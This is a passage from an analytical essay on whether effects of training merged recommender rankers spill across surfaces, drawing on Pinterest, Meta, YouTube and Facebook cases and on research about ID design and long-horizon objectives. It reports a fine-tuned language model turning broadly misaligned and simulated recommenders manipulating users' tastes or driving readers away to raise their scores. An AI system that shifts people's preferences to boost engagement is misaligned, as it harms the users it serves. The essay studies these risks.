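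They also tracked how often people hid or saved an advert, which the model was not directly trained to predict. On the home feed, hiding fell by 0.2% and saving rose by 7.7%. The paper gives identical results for search and related pictures on all six measures, which looks like a copying error, so the home feed results are safer to rely on.

A second live test is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues changed the merged model so that its forecast of a long click depended on its forecast of a click, since a long click requires a click. Clicks per impression moved by less than 1% on every surface, while hiding of adverts fell by 6.2% among related pictures and rose by 4.4% in search. If these figures are right, changing how the model predicts clicks affected hiding, which those predictions don't cover, much more than it affected clicking, and in opposite directions on two surfaces. But people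 probably hide few adverts, so the percentages could be mostly chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. Both versions tested were merged models, so the test can't show whether separate models would have behaved differently.

The same paper gives reason to doubt that containment was perfect before the merger. Yang and colleagues list frequent shifts, in which one surface or task improves while another gets worse, among the drawbacks of having one model per surface or task. They don't explain the cause, but shared advertising budgets are one possibility.

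Pinterest has since begun to merge its heavier advert rankers. *Unifying Ads Engagement Modeling Across Pinterest Surfaces* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes three models, for the home feed, search and related pictures, which started from similar designs and diverged. Pinterest has combined the home feed and search models and plans to add the third. Some techniques had given no consistent gain, or too little to justify their cost, when tried on one surface alone. They worked better in the combined model, which used features and data from both surfaces.

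Complete sharing was a poor fit here too. A single correction layer for both surfaces mixed their click rates, and separate layers did better in live tests. The engineers also export a separate version of the trained model for each surface, so each surface can use a different architecture while still benefiting from joint training. The number of deployed model files is therefore weak evidence of isolation, since two files might share no storage and still contain weights that the same training run produced from both surfaces' clicks.

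### Meta's foundation models

Meta has kept hundreds of models for individual surfaces and trains much larger models to teach them. One of these larger models, GEM, is used for advertising and is trained on people's responses to adverts and ordinary posts across several apps. Meta gives the example of using responses to video adverts on Instagram to improve predictions for Facebook's feed.

One method of teaching is distillation, in which a smaller model trains to match both a larger model's predictions and what users actually did. Suppose GEM predicts an 8% chance that a user will click an advert, and the user ignores it. If both targets have equal weight, the surface model trains towards 4% instead of zero, because log loss is linear in the label and so averaging the losses is the same as averaging the labels. GEM's predictions can arrive late or suit another surface better, so Meta adds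 a small adapter that corrects them using recent outcomes. GEM also supplies embeddings as inputs and lets surface models reuse some of its components. Some models learn from GEM directly, and others learn through intermediate models for particular domains.

According to Meta, GEM increased advert conversions, such as purchases, by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. A later system, which *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as Meta's largest user model, raised conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels by 4.3%. These are large effects for surfaces whose final rankers still have their own weights.

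Meta's "foundation-expert" design relies on embeddings alone. Machine Learning at Scale's *A Blueprint for Scaling Recommender Systems* explains that, unlike the older shared user vectors, each vector represents a person's interest in a particular item, because the foundation model processes the person's history together with the candidate item. A small expert model for each surface takes this vector as an input and makes the final prediction. These experts are whole models, unlike the ones inside MMoE, and each needs 20% to 40% of the computing power of a standalone model.

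Meta uses a transfer ratio to measure the share of an improvement in the foundation model that also appears in the expert. If the foundation model's accuracy improves by 1% and the expert's by 0.64%, the ratio is 0.64. Reported ratios range from 0.64 to 1.0, so most or all of the improvement transfers.

The ratio describes improvements, and Meta has published no equivalent for faults in the foundation model, which would reach the experts by the same route. The containment is one-sided because retraining the expert for Reels can't change the weights or embeddings that Facebook's feed uses, but retraining the foundation model changes an input to both. The system therefore trains each expert on embeddings from the version of the foundation model that the expert will use when serving.

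### What the tests could have caught

In all these mergers, the effects that companies report crossing between surfaces are gains or losses in prediction quality and the resulting changes in clicks, views or revenue. The exceptions are Pinterest's figures on hidden and saved adverts and Netflix's warning about personalisation. No company reports that a merged ranker trained on one surface began to favour a different type of content on another.

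That silence is weak evidence, because hardly anyone was measuring this. AUC doesn't take into account what the items contain. If a merged model learned from a video feed that angry posts get clicks, and then ranked them higher in search, its AUC in search might well improve, and engineers would record the change as a success. Averages could also hide a problem on a small surface, and a merger that caused serious trouble would probably never have been published.

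The silence does rule out the possibility that shared weights routinely caused gross failures. STAR was serving more than 60 surfaces by 2021, and if it had ranked nonsense on any large one, clicks and revenue would have fallen.

Most of these studies compare models that trained together with models that trained apart. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers instead took a working model, trained it further on one narrow task and examined its behaviour on others. Engineers could do the same with a merged ranker. They would save a copy, train it for another week on search clicks alone, and replay recorded home-feed requests through both versions. Comparing the AUCs would measure negative transfer, but to find any other effects they would also have to look at the posts that had moved up.

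## Separate the effect of isolation from that of opaque IDs and narrow outputs

Suppose engineers retrained a merged ranker on search clicks alone and found nothing odd in the home feed. The objective might be harmless, but most merged rankers still identify items by arbitrary numbers and can only put existing items in order, and these limits could also explain the result.

### Why an ID carries no meaning

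Imagine giving every item in a catalogue a new number at random and moving its table row to match. If item *j* becomes item π(*j*), its row *v*ⱼ moves to position π(*j*). Every logged example now contains a different number but retrieves the same row, so the forecast and the loss stay the same:

*L*(*φ*, *U*, *V*; *D*) = *L*(*φ*, *U*, *V*′; *D*′)

Here *φ* is the dense weights, *U* and *V* are the user and item tables, and *D* is the log. The primes mark the renumbered versions. The gradients are also the same, except that they apply to the renumbered rows, so the two training runs remain equivalent at every step. The starting values make no difference on average, because engineers usually fill every row with random numbers from the same distribution. The model therefore can't learn anything from the numbering, and the same argument applies to user IDs.

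*Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* (Hartford, Graham and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that shuffling the rows and columns of a table of ratings doesn't change the problem of filling its gaps. But once a model has trained, each row of its parameters belongs to a particular item. If an engineer connected a film recommender to a shoe shop, shoe 7 would get the row for film 7, which holds no information about shoes.

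The argument applies only to the IDs. Many production models also use inputs that have meaning, such as an item's language or the words in a query, and those can link one catalogue to another. Hash collisions also link items, but at random.

### Two catalogues, one set of dense layers

Suppose a video surface and a bookshop share the dense weights *a* and *b* of the earlier click model, *z* = *a*·*u*·*v* + *b*, but no users or items. At first *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0. One reader's row is 1, a horror novel's is 2 and a cookbook's is 0.5, so the model predicts a 73.1% chance of a click on the novel and 56.2% on the cookbook.

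Horror clips then do very well on the video surface, and training there raises *a* to 0.6 and lowers *b* to −0.2. In the bookshop, the novel stays at 73.1% and the cookbook falls to 52.5%. The change depends on how well the reader and the book already match, not on what the book is about, even though it looks as if a taste for horror has crossed over. If this reader had preferred cookery, so that the cookbook's row was 2 and the novel's was 0.5, the same video training would have lowered the novel instead.

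Only general patterns carry over, namely how much a good match raises the chance of a click (*a*) and how readily people click at all (*b*). Larger dense layers could learn richer patterns, such as how quickly people tire of repetition. A topic can carry over only if it leaves the same statistical pattern on both surfaces. For example, if horror is niche on both, a model that learns to favour niche videos may also favour horror novels, along with every other niche book.

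Information could also pass between the surfaces through shared users. Suppose the reader also watches the videos, both surfaces use the same user row, and a run of horror clips raises that row from 1 to 1.2 while *a* and *b* stay the same. The novel's forecast rises from 73.1% to 76.9%, and the cookbook's only from 56.2% to 57.4%. With longer rows, people who click the same items drift in the same direction, so the surfaces could share information about horror even though every ID is still opaque. Meta's shared user vectors, which improved forecasts in Messenger by learning from clicks in Facebook's feed, relied on this overlap in users.

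### What transfers without shared users

Wang, Rathi and Sundaram (2024) say in *A Pre-trained Zero-shot Sequential Recommendation Framework via Popularity Dynamics* that most research on transfer between recommenders assumes some overlap in users or items. Their model, PrepRec, needs no such overlap and uses no IDs or descriptions. It represents each item by its recent popularity relative to the rest of the catalogue, over periods of ten days and two days, and predicts a user's next choice from the popularity histories of that user's earlier choices.

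Wang and colleagues trained PrepRec on one dataset and tested it on another without further training. In each test, PrepRec ranked the item a user chose next against 100 other items. The table shows how often that item reached the top ten. Random ranking would put it there about 10% of the time.

| Tested on | Always listing the most popular | PrepRec trained on the same data | Best transfer | Worst transfer |
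|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon office products | 45.0% | 53.6% | 54.3% (from tools) | 50.3% (from music) |
| Amazon tools | 45.9% | 55.1% | 54.0% (from office products) | 47.0% (from Epinions) |
| Douban films | 58.6% | 90.8% | 88.1% (from tools) | 83.6% (from music) |
| Douban music | 51.9% | 78.2% | 81.1% (from films) | 74.9% (from tools) |
| Epinions product reviews | 43.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% (from films) | 71.7% (from tools) |

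PrepRec, trained on purchases of tools, predicted choices of films almost as well as a model trained on films. It can't have learned anything about films, so it transferred a pattern in how people move between popular and obscure items. The test may overstate how well PrepRec predicts, because most of the 100 rival items are obscure, which makes popularity an unusually good clue. When Wang and colleagues chose popular rivals more often, the score for always listing the most popular items fell to 19.7% on music, while PrepRec's fell only to 73.9%. However, that check used a model trained on the music data, so it didn't test transfer.

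Hartford and colleagues had earlier transferred a network with no parameters for particular users or items. Each layer combines a rating with the averages of its row, its column and the whole ratings table. They trained the network on 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, then gave it some of the ratings from other datasets and had it predict the rest. Its error was higher than that of the same network trained on the dataset being tested, by 4% on Douban, 9% on Flixster's film ratings and about 17% on Yahoo's music ratings.

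Both models were designed to transfer. An ordinary click model stores most of what it learns in its rows, so less would carry over to a new catalogue. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how little an ID model can do without trained rows. It compares two versions of one sequential recommender. One looks up a row for each item, and the other computes the item's vector from its headline or cover image. The datasets covered 630,000 readers of Microsoft's news service, 500,000 customers of the clothing chain H&M and 400,000 users of the video site Bilibili. The table shows how often the user's next item was among the model's ten best guesses from the whole catalogue. For ordinary items, it gives the result for the best content version.

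| Dataset | Ordinary items: IDs | Ordinary items: content | New items: IDs | New items: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 17.71% | 18.68% | 0.0125% | 0.59% |
| Clothes | 6.84% | 7.24% | 0.0115% | 0.68% |
| Videos | 3.03% | 3.28% | 0.0078% | 0.083% |

On new items, the ID version's scores are exactly what chance would give. Ten random picks from 80,000 articles include the right one 0.0125% of the time, and the scores for clothes and videos also match chance. Training on millions of clicks on old articles did not help the model recommend new ones, as the relabelling argument predicts.

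Yuan and colleagues also state that ID models cannot move between platforms, but they chose not to test this, so their new-item results are only indirect evidence about transfer. Their other results help explain why companies kept opaque IDs. IDs were slightly better for news articles with at least 200 clicks, and clearly better on all three datasets when the recommender was a simple two-tower network. The best content versions could also take more than 100 times as much computing to train.

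Text gives different catalogues a common vocabulary. *Zero-Shot Recommender Systems* (2021) replaces IDs with written descriptions so that a model can serve a catalogue with entirely new users and items. A review of industry work, *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs*, describes beeFormer, a text-based recommender that did better when trained on films and books together than on either alone.

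### How semantic IDs bring back meaning

Semantic IDs are a compromise between arbitrary numbers and full descriptions. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) build them for Amazon products in stages. A language model first turns a product's title, price, brand and category into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a small network then compresses this to 32.

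The next stage, quantisation, replaces the 32 numbers with a few codes. It uses three codebooks, each a list of 256 reference vectors. The program finds the vector in the first codebook nearest to the embedding, records that vector's position as the first code, and subtracts the vector from the embedding. It repeats this on the remainder with the second codebook, then on the new remainder with the third. If two products get the same three codes, the program adds a fourth code to distinguish them.

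A miniature version with single numbers shows how this works. Let the codebooks be (0, 10, 20), (−3, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, 1).

| Item | Embedding | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9 | 2 (subtract 10, leaving 2.9) | 3 (subtract 3, leaving −0.1) | 2 |
| B | 14.1 | 2 (subtract 10, leaving 4.1) | 3 (subtract 3, leaving 1.1) | 3 |
| C | 21.0 | 3 (subtract 20, leaving 1.0) | 2 (subtract 0, leaving 1.0) | 3 |

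A and B are close together and share their first two codes. B and C share only the third code, which means little by itself because it corrects a different starting point for each.

*Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's advert ranker turns such codes into shared parameters. The ranker has a row of parameters for each opening sequence of codes, and it adds together the rows that match an advert. In the paper's illustration, the first code might stand for food, the first two for pizza, and all three for pizza adverts in English. An English pizza advert and a Spanish one would share the food and pizza rows but not the third row.

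If a click on the English advert moves each of its three rows by *d*, its vector moves by 3*d*. The Spanish advert's vector moves by 2*d*, a burger advert's moves by *d*, and a shoe advert's doesn't move. If each advert had an opaque ID with its own separate row, only the English advert's vector would move.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of Meta's ranker, training it on four days of data and evaluating it on the next six hours. Sharing helped most when an item had no history of its own. For adverts that had not appeared in training, semantic IDs lowered normalised entropy by 0.33% compared with a separate row for each advert, and by 0.41% compared with random hashing. Meta considers 0.02% significant. For the least-shown 94% of adverts, the improvement over separate rows was only 0.02%, and the most popular adverts did very slightly worse.

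That comparison changes both how much items share parameters and which items share them. Rajput and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the codes' meaning. They trained the same network with random codes, which also make items share parameters, but regardless of content. Replacing random codes with semantic ones raised how often the right product was among the top five from 0.7% to 2.6% for sports goods, from 3.0% to 4.5% for beauty products and from 3.6% to 5.2% for toys.

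The codes are only approximate. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (Singh, Vu and colleagues, 2023) measured the average cosine similarity between the content embeddings of YouTube videos with matching codes. It was 0.41 for videos that share only the first code, 0.68 for two codes and 0.91 for three. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that quantisation substantially changes which items count as close neighbours. Even so, companies now use semantic IDs widely. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists rankers that use them at Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. *SID-Coord* (2026) reports that adding semantic IDs to ordinary IDs in Kuaishou's video search raised AUC by 0.33% overall and 0.42% for rarely watched videos.

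### A test that separates IDs from isolation

Semantic IDs let engineers vary the meaning of IDs while keeping the objective the same. Suppose engineers train the video surface on horror clips and then replay recorded requests from the bookshop, again with no shared users. The theory predicts a different result for each design.

| Design | Predicted change in the bookshop's forecasts |
|---|---|
| Separate weights, either kind of ID | None |
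| Shared dense layers, opaque IDs | Some, depending on patterns of behaviour but not directly on topic |
| Shared dense layers and code tables, semantic IDs | Some everywhere, with an extra change for horror novels |

As a control, engineers could give the books random codes, as Rajput and colleagues did with Amazon products. If horror novels still changed more than other books, their topic could not be the reason.

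The published tests of semantic IDs measure accuracy and business results but not this kind of spillover. They do show that with content-based sharing, clicks on one item change the forecasts for similar items, mostly for the better. Opaque IDs therefore did prevent effects from spreading by topic in this way, but effects could already spread through shared users. When a company's surfaces serve the same people, opaque IDs probably explain less of the containment than one would expect from the relabelling argument.

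### What a ranker is able to do wrong

GPT-4o could praise Nazi ideology after training on insecure code because it can write any sentence. A click model produces no text, so it could not insult anyone or give dangerous medical advice, no matter how training changed its weights.

The limit comes from the output rather than the type of network. *Architecture Is All You Need* (Foley, Agah and Kakinada, 2025) describes a film recommender built at Comcast on the design of Meta's Llama language models. Instead of fragments of words, its vocabulary has one token for each of about 10,000 films, plus a few special tokens for tasks such as predicting a rating. The model has much the same structure as a chatbot, but it can recommend only films in its catalogue. Recommenders that generate text can recommend films that do not exist.

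Rajput and colleagues' model falls in between. It generates four codes in a row, each with 256 possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations for catalogues of 10,000 to 20,000 products. Between 0.1% and 1.6% of its top ten predictions matched no product. Software can discard those so that users see only real products.

Because rankers have such narrow outputs, the lack of observed misalignment in them is weak evidence about their objective. Asking a model for its opinions can't reveal misalignment if the model has no way to express them. Training might still have caused a broad change inside the network that doesn't show in its click forecasts. Engineers could check by saving the network's internal vectors before and after a retrain, then training a small model on each set to predict something else, such as whether a post is hostile. If the model trained on the later vectors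 did better, the retrain would have changed more than the ranking task required.

Replaying requests would separate the effect of narrow outputs from that of isolation. Of the two, only isolation limits how much the probabilities on the other surface can change.

### Can ranking alone do broad harm?

One objection is that the order matters a great deal. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose and arrange ten posts from 1,000 candidates, and some of those lists could consist entirely of hostile or misleading posts. A ranker can't write Nazi propaganda, but it can put propaganda that someone else has posted at the top of millions of feeds.

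Changes in ranking can also be large. Microsoft gave Bing's web-page recommendations better page descriptions and a ranker trained on quality as well as clicks. According to *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs*, clickbait fell by 31% and pages from sources with little authority fell by 35%, although low-quality pages had tended to get more clicks. The new descriptions may account for part of these declines. A ranker could presumably shift the mix of pages just as far in the other direction.

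How far the objection succeeds depends on whether containment refers to weights or outputs. The width of the output is irrelevant for weights, because training can change a shared layer as much in a click model as in a chatbot. The objection partly holds for outputs, because a narrow output prevents spillover from producing a new kind of behaviour, such as writing threats, although it doesn't limit how much spillover can change which existing items people see.

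Narrow outputs offer much less protection against effects in the world. People read the posts, act on them and share them, and they can do all of this outside the feed that showed the posts. At that point, only the stock of available items and the rules that remove some of them before display limit the harm. The same ranking error could therefore be trivial in a catalogue of garden tools and serious in a feed where anyone can post.

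## Change the objective while parameters stay separate

A ranker's narrow output limits the kinds of harm it can do, but it may also have learned little from the classical objective that would matter on other surfaces. Engineers trained a click model to predict one person's response to one showing of one item. Several companies later changed that objective but kept much of their engineering, so we can examine the objective and the engineering separately.

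### The argument from short-sightedness

Suppose that provocative videos make people more irritable, and that irritable people are easier to predict. Showing such a video today would lower a click model's loss next week. Training can't account for this effect, because the gradient for today's example depends only on today's forecast and today's click. Next week's examples enter the loss as fixed data, even if an earlier ranking caused them. Likewise, if Explore makes a golfer click more in Stories, those clicks don't enter the Explore model's loss.

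Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward over a series of actions, has a notation for this. The value of showing item *a* to a user in state *s* is, on average,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the user's state afterwards and *a*′ is what the system shows next. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and a click model is the case where *γ* = 0. Suppose a viewer watches a clip for six minutes and then leaves, but would watch a documentary for five minutes and then something else for four more. The clip scores higher at *γ* = 0, by 6 to 5, and the documentary scores higher at *γ* = 1, by 9 to 6.

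The argument has a serious gap because it rules out only effects that training rewards, and effects elsewhere can also be accidental. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the objective was just as short-sighted, since it rewarded only matching the example answers, yet the model sometimes praised Nazis. A short-sighted objective therefore can't be enough for containment when tasks share weights, although it might still reduce spillover.

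### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to attract views, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. It then announced that it would favour videos that increase total watch time, including time from later views. This is a longer-term objective than clicks, but YouTube didn't explain in the announcement how its models credited a video for later views.

The change immediately cut views by 20%, YouTube later said, while watch time across the site rose. The site-wide figure includes watch time from the suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether other surfaces gained or lost watch time.

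YouTube began to reward watch time in suggested videos in March, and later announced that it had begun to do so in search too. If the first change had carried over to search by itself, YouTube would have had less need for a second. Some of this separation seems to persist. Search Engine Journal quotes a YouTube representative as saying that "traffic sources primarily affect the same traffic source", so a viewer who arrives from Google and soon leaves should have little effect on a video's chances of being recommended on the home page.

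The new objective did affect more than the suggestions, because creators changed their videos in response. Some made them shorter so that viewers would finish them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this would probably not work. The same videos can appear in search and on the home page, so when creators respond to one surface's objective, they also change the videos that the other surfaces rank. YouTube published no figures on how common these changes were.

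Even when the rankers aimed to increase watch time, they apparently missed some long-term effects. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The demotion would not have raised watch time if the rankers had already maximized it over the long term. YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't answer.

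### Facebook rewards "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change is better documented, because journalists obtained the company's internal memos. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced that the feed would prioritize posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the new formula gave more weight to the predicted chance that a post would produce an interaction.

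Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

Changing points like these can reverse a ranking without retraining, as with the weights in Explore's formula. A divisive article that draws a few significant comments can overtake a holiday photo that draws many likes. The live ranking formula may have used different numbers.

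Within the feed, the results were mixed. People spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured.

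The change also affected publishers outside Facebook. Compared with the previous six months, traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. Mosseri had warned that publishers might lose visitors because showing more posts from friends left less room for other posts. Some of the decline may have had other causes.

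Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. Parties in Spain reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions. If so, the effects of a ranking objective spread well beyond the feed, to what parties offered voters. But these are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an incentive to blame Facebook for their negative campaigning. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed.

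The American evidence is suggestive at best. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) found in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* that users shared local Republican parties' posts twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts in early 2019, although the Democrats posted more. They conclude only that the algorithm may have been responsible. According to Miami University's *new research shows facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022), the rise began in the autumn of 2018, months after Mosseri's announcement. Facebook also changes its ranking often and gradually (*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, 2025), which makes it hard to attribute a trend to any one change.

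One part of the new formula, "downstream MSI", covered events further ahead than a click forecast does. It raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this component limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, declined to extend the change widely if it would reduce engagement by much. So the longer-range part of the objective apparently caused some of the harm.

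All these effects reached the outside world through people who read, wrote or shared posts. Hagey and Horwitz do not report that the change made any other ranker, such as Instagram's, favour divisive posts.

### Recommenders that learn from what happens later

Neither company said how much of its software it rebuilt for these changes. YouTube's work on reinforcement learning is better described.

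Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, present one of the many models that choose candidates for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside a playing video. A separate ranker then orders the candidates. The model assigns each of millions of videos a probability of selection, π(*a*|*s*). For each logged video, training moves the weights in proportion to

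*R* ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights and *R* is the reward that the user's activity produced over a period of four to ten hours. The larger *R* is, the more the step raises that video's probability. A video therefore gets credit for what the user watches afterwards.

The logs come from older recommenders, so training on them favors videos those systems showed often. In one simulation, ten videos have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst one ten times as often as the best. Without correction, training gives each video a probability proportional to its reward times its past exposure, so the best video gets only 4.5% and the two in the middle get 13.6% each. Weighting each example by π/β, where β is the old system's probability of choosing that video, corrects this, and the simulated model learns to pick the best video every time.

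To estimate β, the engineers added a second output to the same network. Both outputs use the network's internal representation of the user, but the engineers blocked the second output's gradient so that training it could not change that representation. This isolates parameters within a single model, but only in one direction, because training the main output still changes the second output's input. Giving the second output its own network brought no measurable improvement.

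In live tests, adding some randomly sampled recommendations to the training data raised viewing time by 0.07%. The π/β correction didn't significantly change viewing time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. A further correction, for recommending many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, each improved version became the control for the next test, so these gains aren't additive. The test and control models always had the same reward, so the tests didn't measure the effect of replacing a short-term objective with a longer one. Engineers still build on the method, for example in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026).

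Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, ran the cleaner experiment. Their method, SlateQ, kept the structure and inputs of YouTube's production ranker and replaced its forecast of immediate engagement with a forecast of long-term engagement. For each video that a user clicked, the training target was

immediate engagement + *γ* Σⱼ *P*(*j*)*Q*(*j*)

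The sum covers the videos on the user's next home page. *P*(*j*) is the chance that the user picks video *j*, and *Q*(*j*) is the model's current estimate of that video's long-term value. The discount gets stronger the longer the user stays away.

Suppose someone watches a video for five minutes. The next home page offers one video worth eight minutes, with a 75% chance of being picked, and another worth four minutes, with a 25% chance. Their expected value is seven minutes. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3 minutes. The old ranker would have learned only from the five minutes.

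Ie and colleagues gave the new ranker to a small share of users for three weeks. These users' sessions had significantly more engagement time than sessions with the production ranker, and the gain was consistent. The paper doesn't report effects on search or other surfaces, or which kinds of video gained. The test shows that a longer-term objective can work in an existing ranker, but an unwanted change in content could have gone unnoticed.

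### A short-sighted loss can still reward long-term effects

Even a model trained only on immediate results may end up acting to influence later ones. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by its own outputs. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Driving readers away improves the score even if nobody wants the recommender to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the training method would not lead a learner to act on it, and "revealed" if it would.

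In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Constant cooperation averages 0 points a step, and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers set *γ* to 0, so the learner should consider only the immediate reward and defect. With ordinary training, it almost always defected.

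They then added population-based training, an outer loop that adjusts the training itself. It runs many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the discount stayed the same, yet with large populations and short intervals the learners often cooperated. Each learner's own training still favoured defection, but steady cooperators scored higher when the outer loop compared learners, so it copied their weights.

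A second test used plain prediction. The learner forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But forecasting above 0.5 for the second number removes all randomness from the first at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2, while forecasting just over 0.5 for the second lowers it to about 1.25. The outer loop again led learners to give up accuracy now to make the task easier later.

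Cooperation doesn't always require an outer loop. Without one, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even with *γ* = 0. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the point it had earned by cooperating one step earlier.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment. With rotation, a learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

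Rotation didn't work well in their more realistic test, a simulated news site. There, showing an article raises a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation, the result shows only that an outer loop can strengthen them.

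Companies also run an outer loop when they A/B test versions of a ranker and launch the best one. If a team judges versions by total time in the app over several weeks, it will tend to launch those that change users' habits or help other surfaces, even though each model's loss concerns a single click. Users normally keep one version throughout a test, so a version benefits from its own earlier effects on them. Rotating users between versions would prevent this. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this kind of selection, but it suggests that classical stacks as a whole were optimized over a longer horizon than their loss functions covered.

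### Recommenders that change what people like

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders using simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect to see. Some tastes make these users choose more predictably, and predictable users are easier to engage. The long-term recommender moved most users' tastes to one region. The short-sighted one moved them in the same direction, but less far. With random recommendations, their tastes drifted in the opposite direction.

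The table gives three scores for the items users chose, based on their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have had after random recommendations. The penalised recommenders trained on all three scores.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
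| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by supplying things its users would not originally have wanted. The penalty largely corrected this, but engagement fell by 30%. The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past choices, which matters because a real company can't observe tastes directly.

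Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which long-term training would manipulate users. In Ie and colleagues' simulation, users had longer sessions after good items, so long-term training instead led to recommendations of much higher quality. Whether long-term training helps or harms people depends on what keeps them engaged, which neither simulation can establish for real users.

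Researchers also disagree about which shifts are bad. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should not try to prevent every change, because people often consent to having their tastes changed. Someone might want to learn to enjoy opera, for example. The paper proposes learning people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues also reject freezing tastes, which is why they included the comparison with random recommendations.

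### What these cases can't show

When two surfaces have separate parameters, no training objective could cause spillover through weights, because the derivative test for exclusive parameters doesn't involve the loss. Engineers could train one surface on clicks, ten hours of viewing or how angry people get, and the other would still give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Containment of weights therefore did not require a short-sighted objective. But the absence of such spillover in these cases is no evidence that longer-term objectives are safe, because separate parameters would have prevented it under any objective. Testing how the objective affects spillover requires systems with shared parameters.

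| | Short-sighted objective | Longer-term objective |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | No spillover through weights is possible | No spillover through weights is possible |
| Shared parameters | Merged rankers: mostly small gains and losses in accuracy | Little evidence |

Chen and colleagues' model comes closest to the last cell, since it serves both the home page and the panel beside a video and learns from hours of later activity. But they didn't train it on one surface and look for changes on the other, and they never varied how long a period of later activity the reward covered.

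Engineers could fill the gap by running the replay test for merged rankers on two copies trained only on search. One copy would learn to predict clicks and the other long-term engagement. Engineers should match the copies on how much they change search results, because a larger update would probably change the home feed more under either objective. If the long-term copy still changed the home feed more, or promoted a different kind of post there, the objective would matter once parameters are shared.

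## Test a language model trained on recommendation or engagement

A language model that recommends products has none of the engineering limits of classical recommenders, because its tasks share weights, its inputs have meaning and it can write any sentence. Researchers have trained such models both to predict a person's next purchase and to win over an audience, and some have checked how this training affected the models' other behaviour.

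### What next-item training erased

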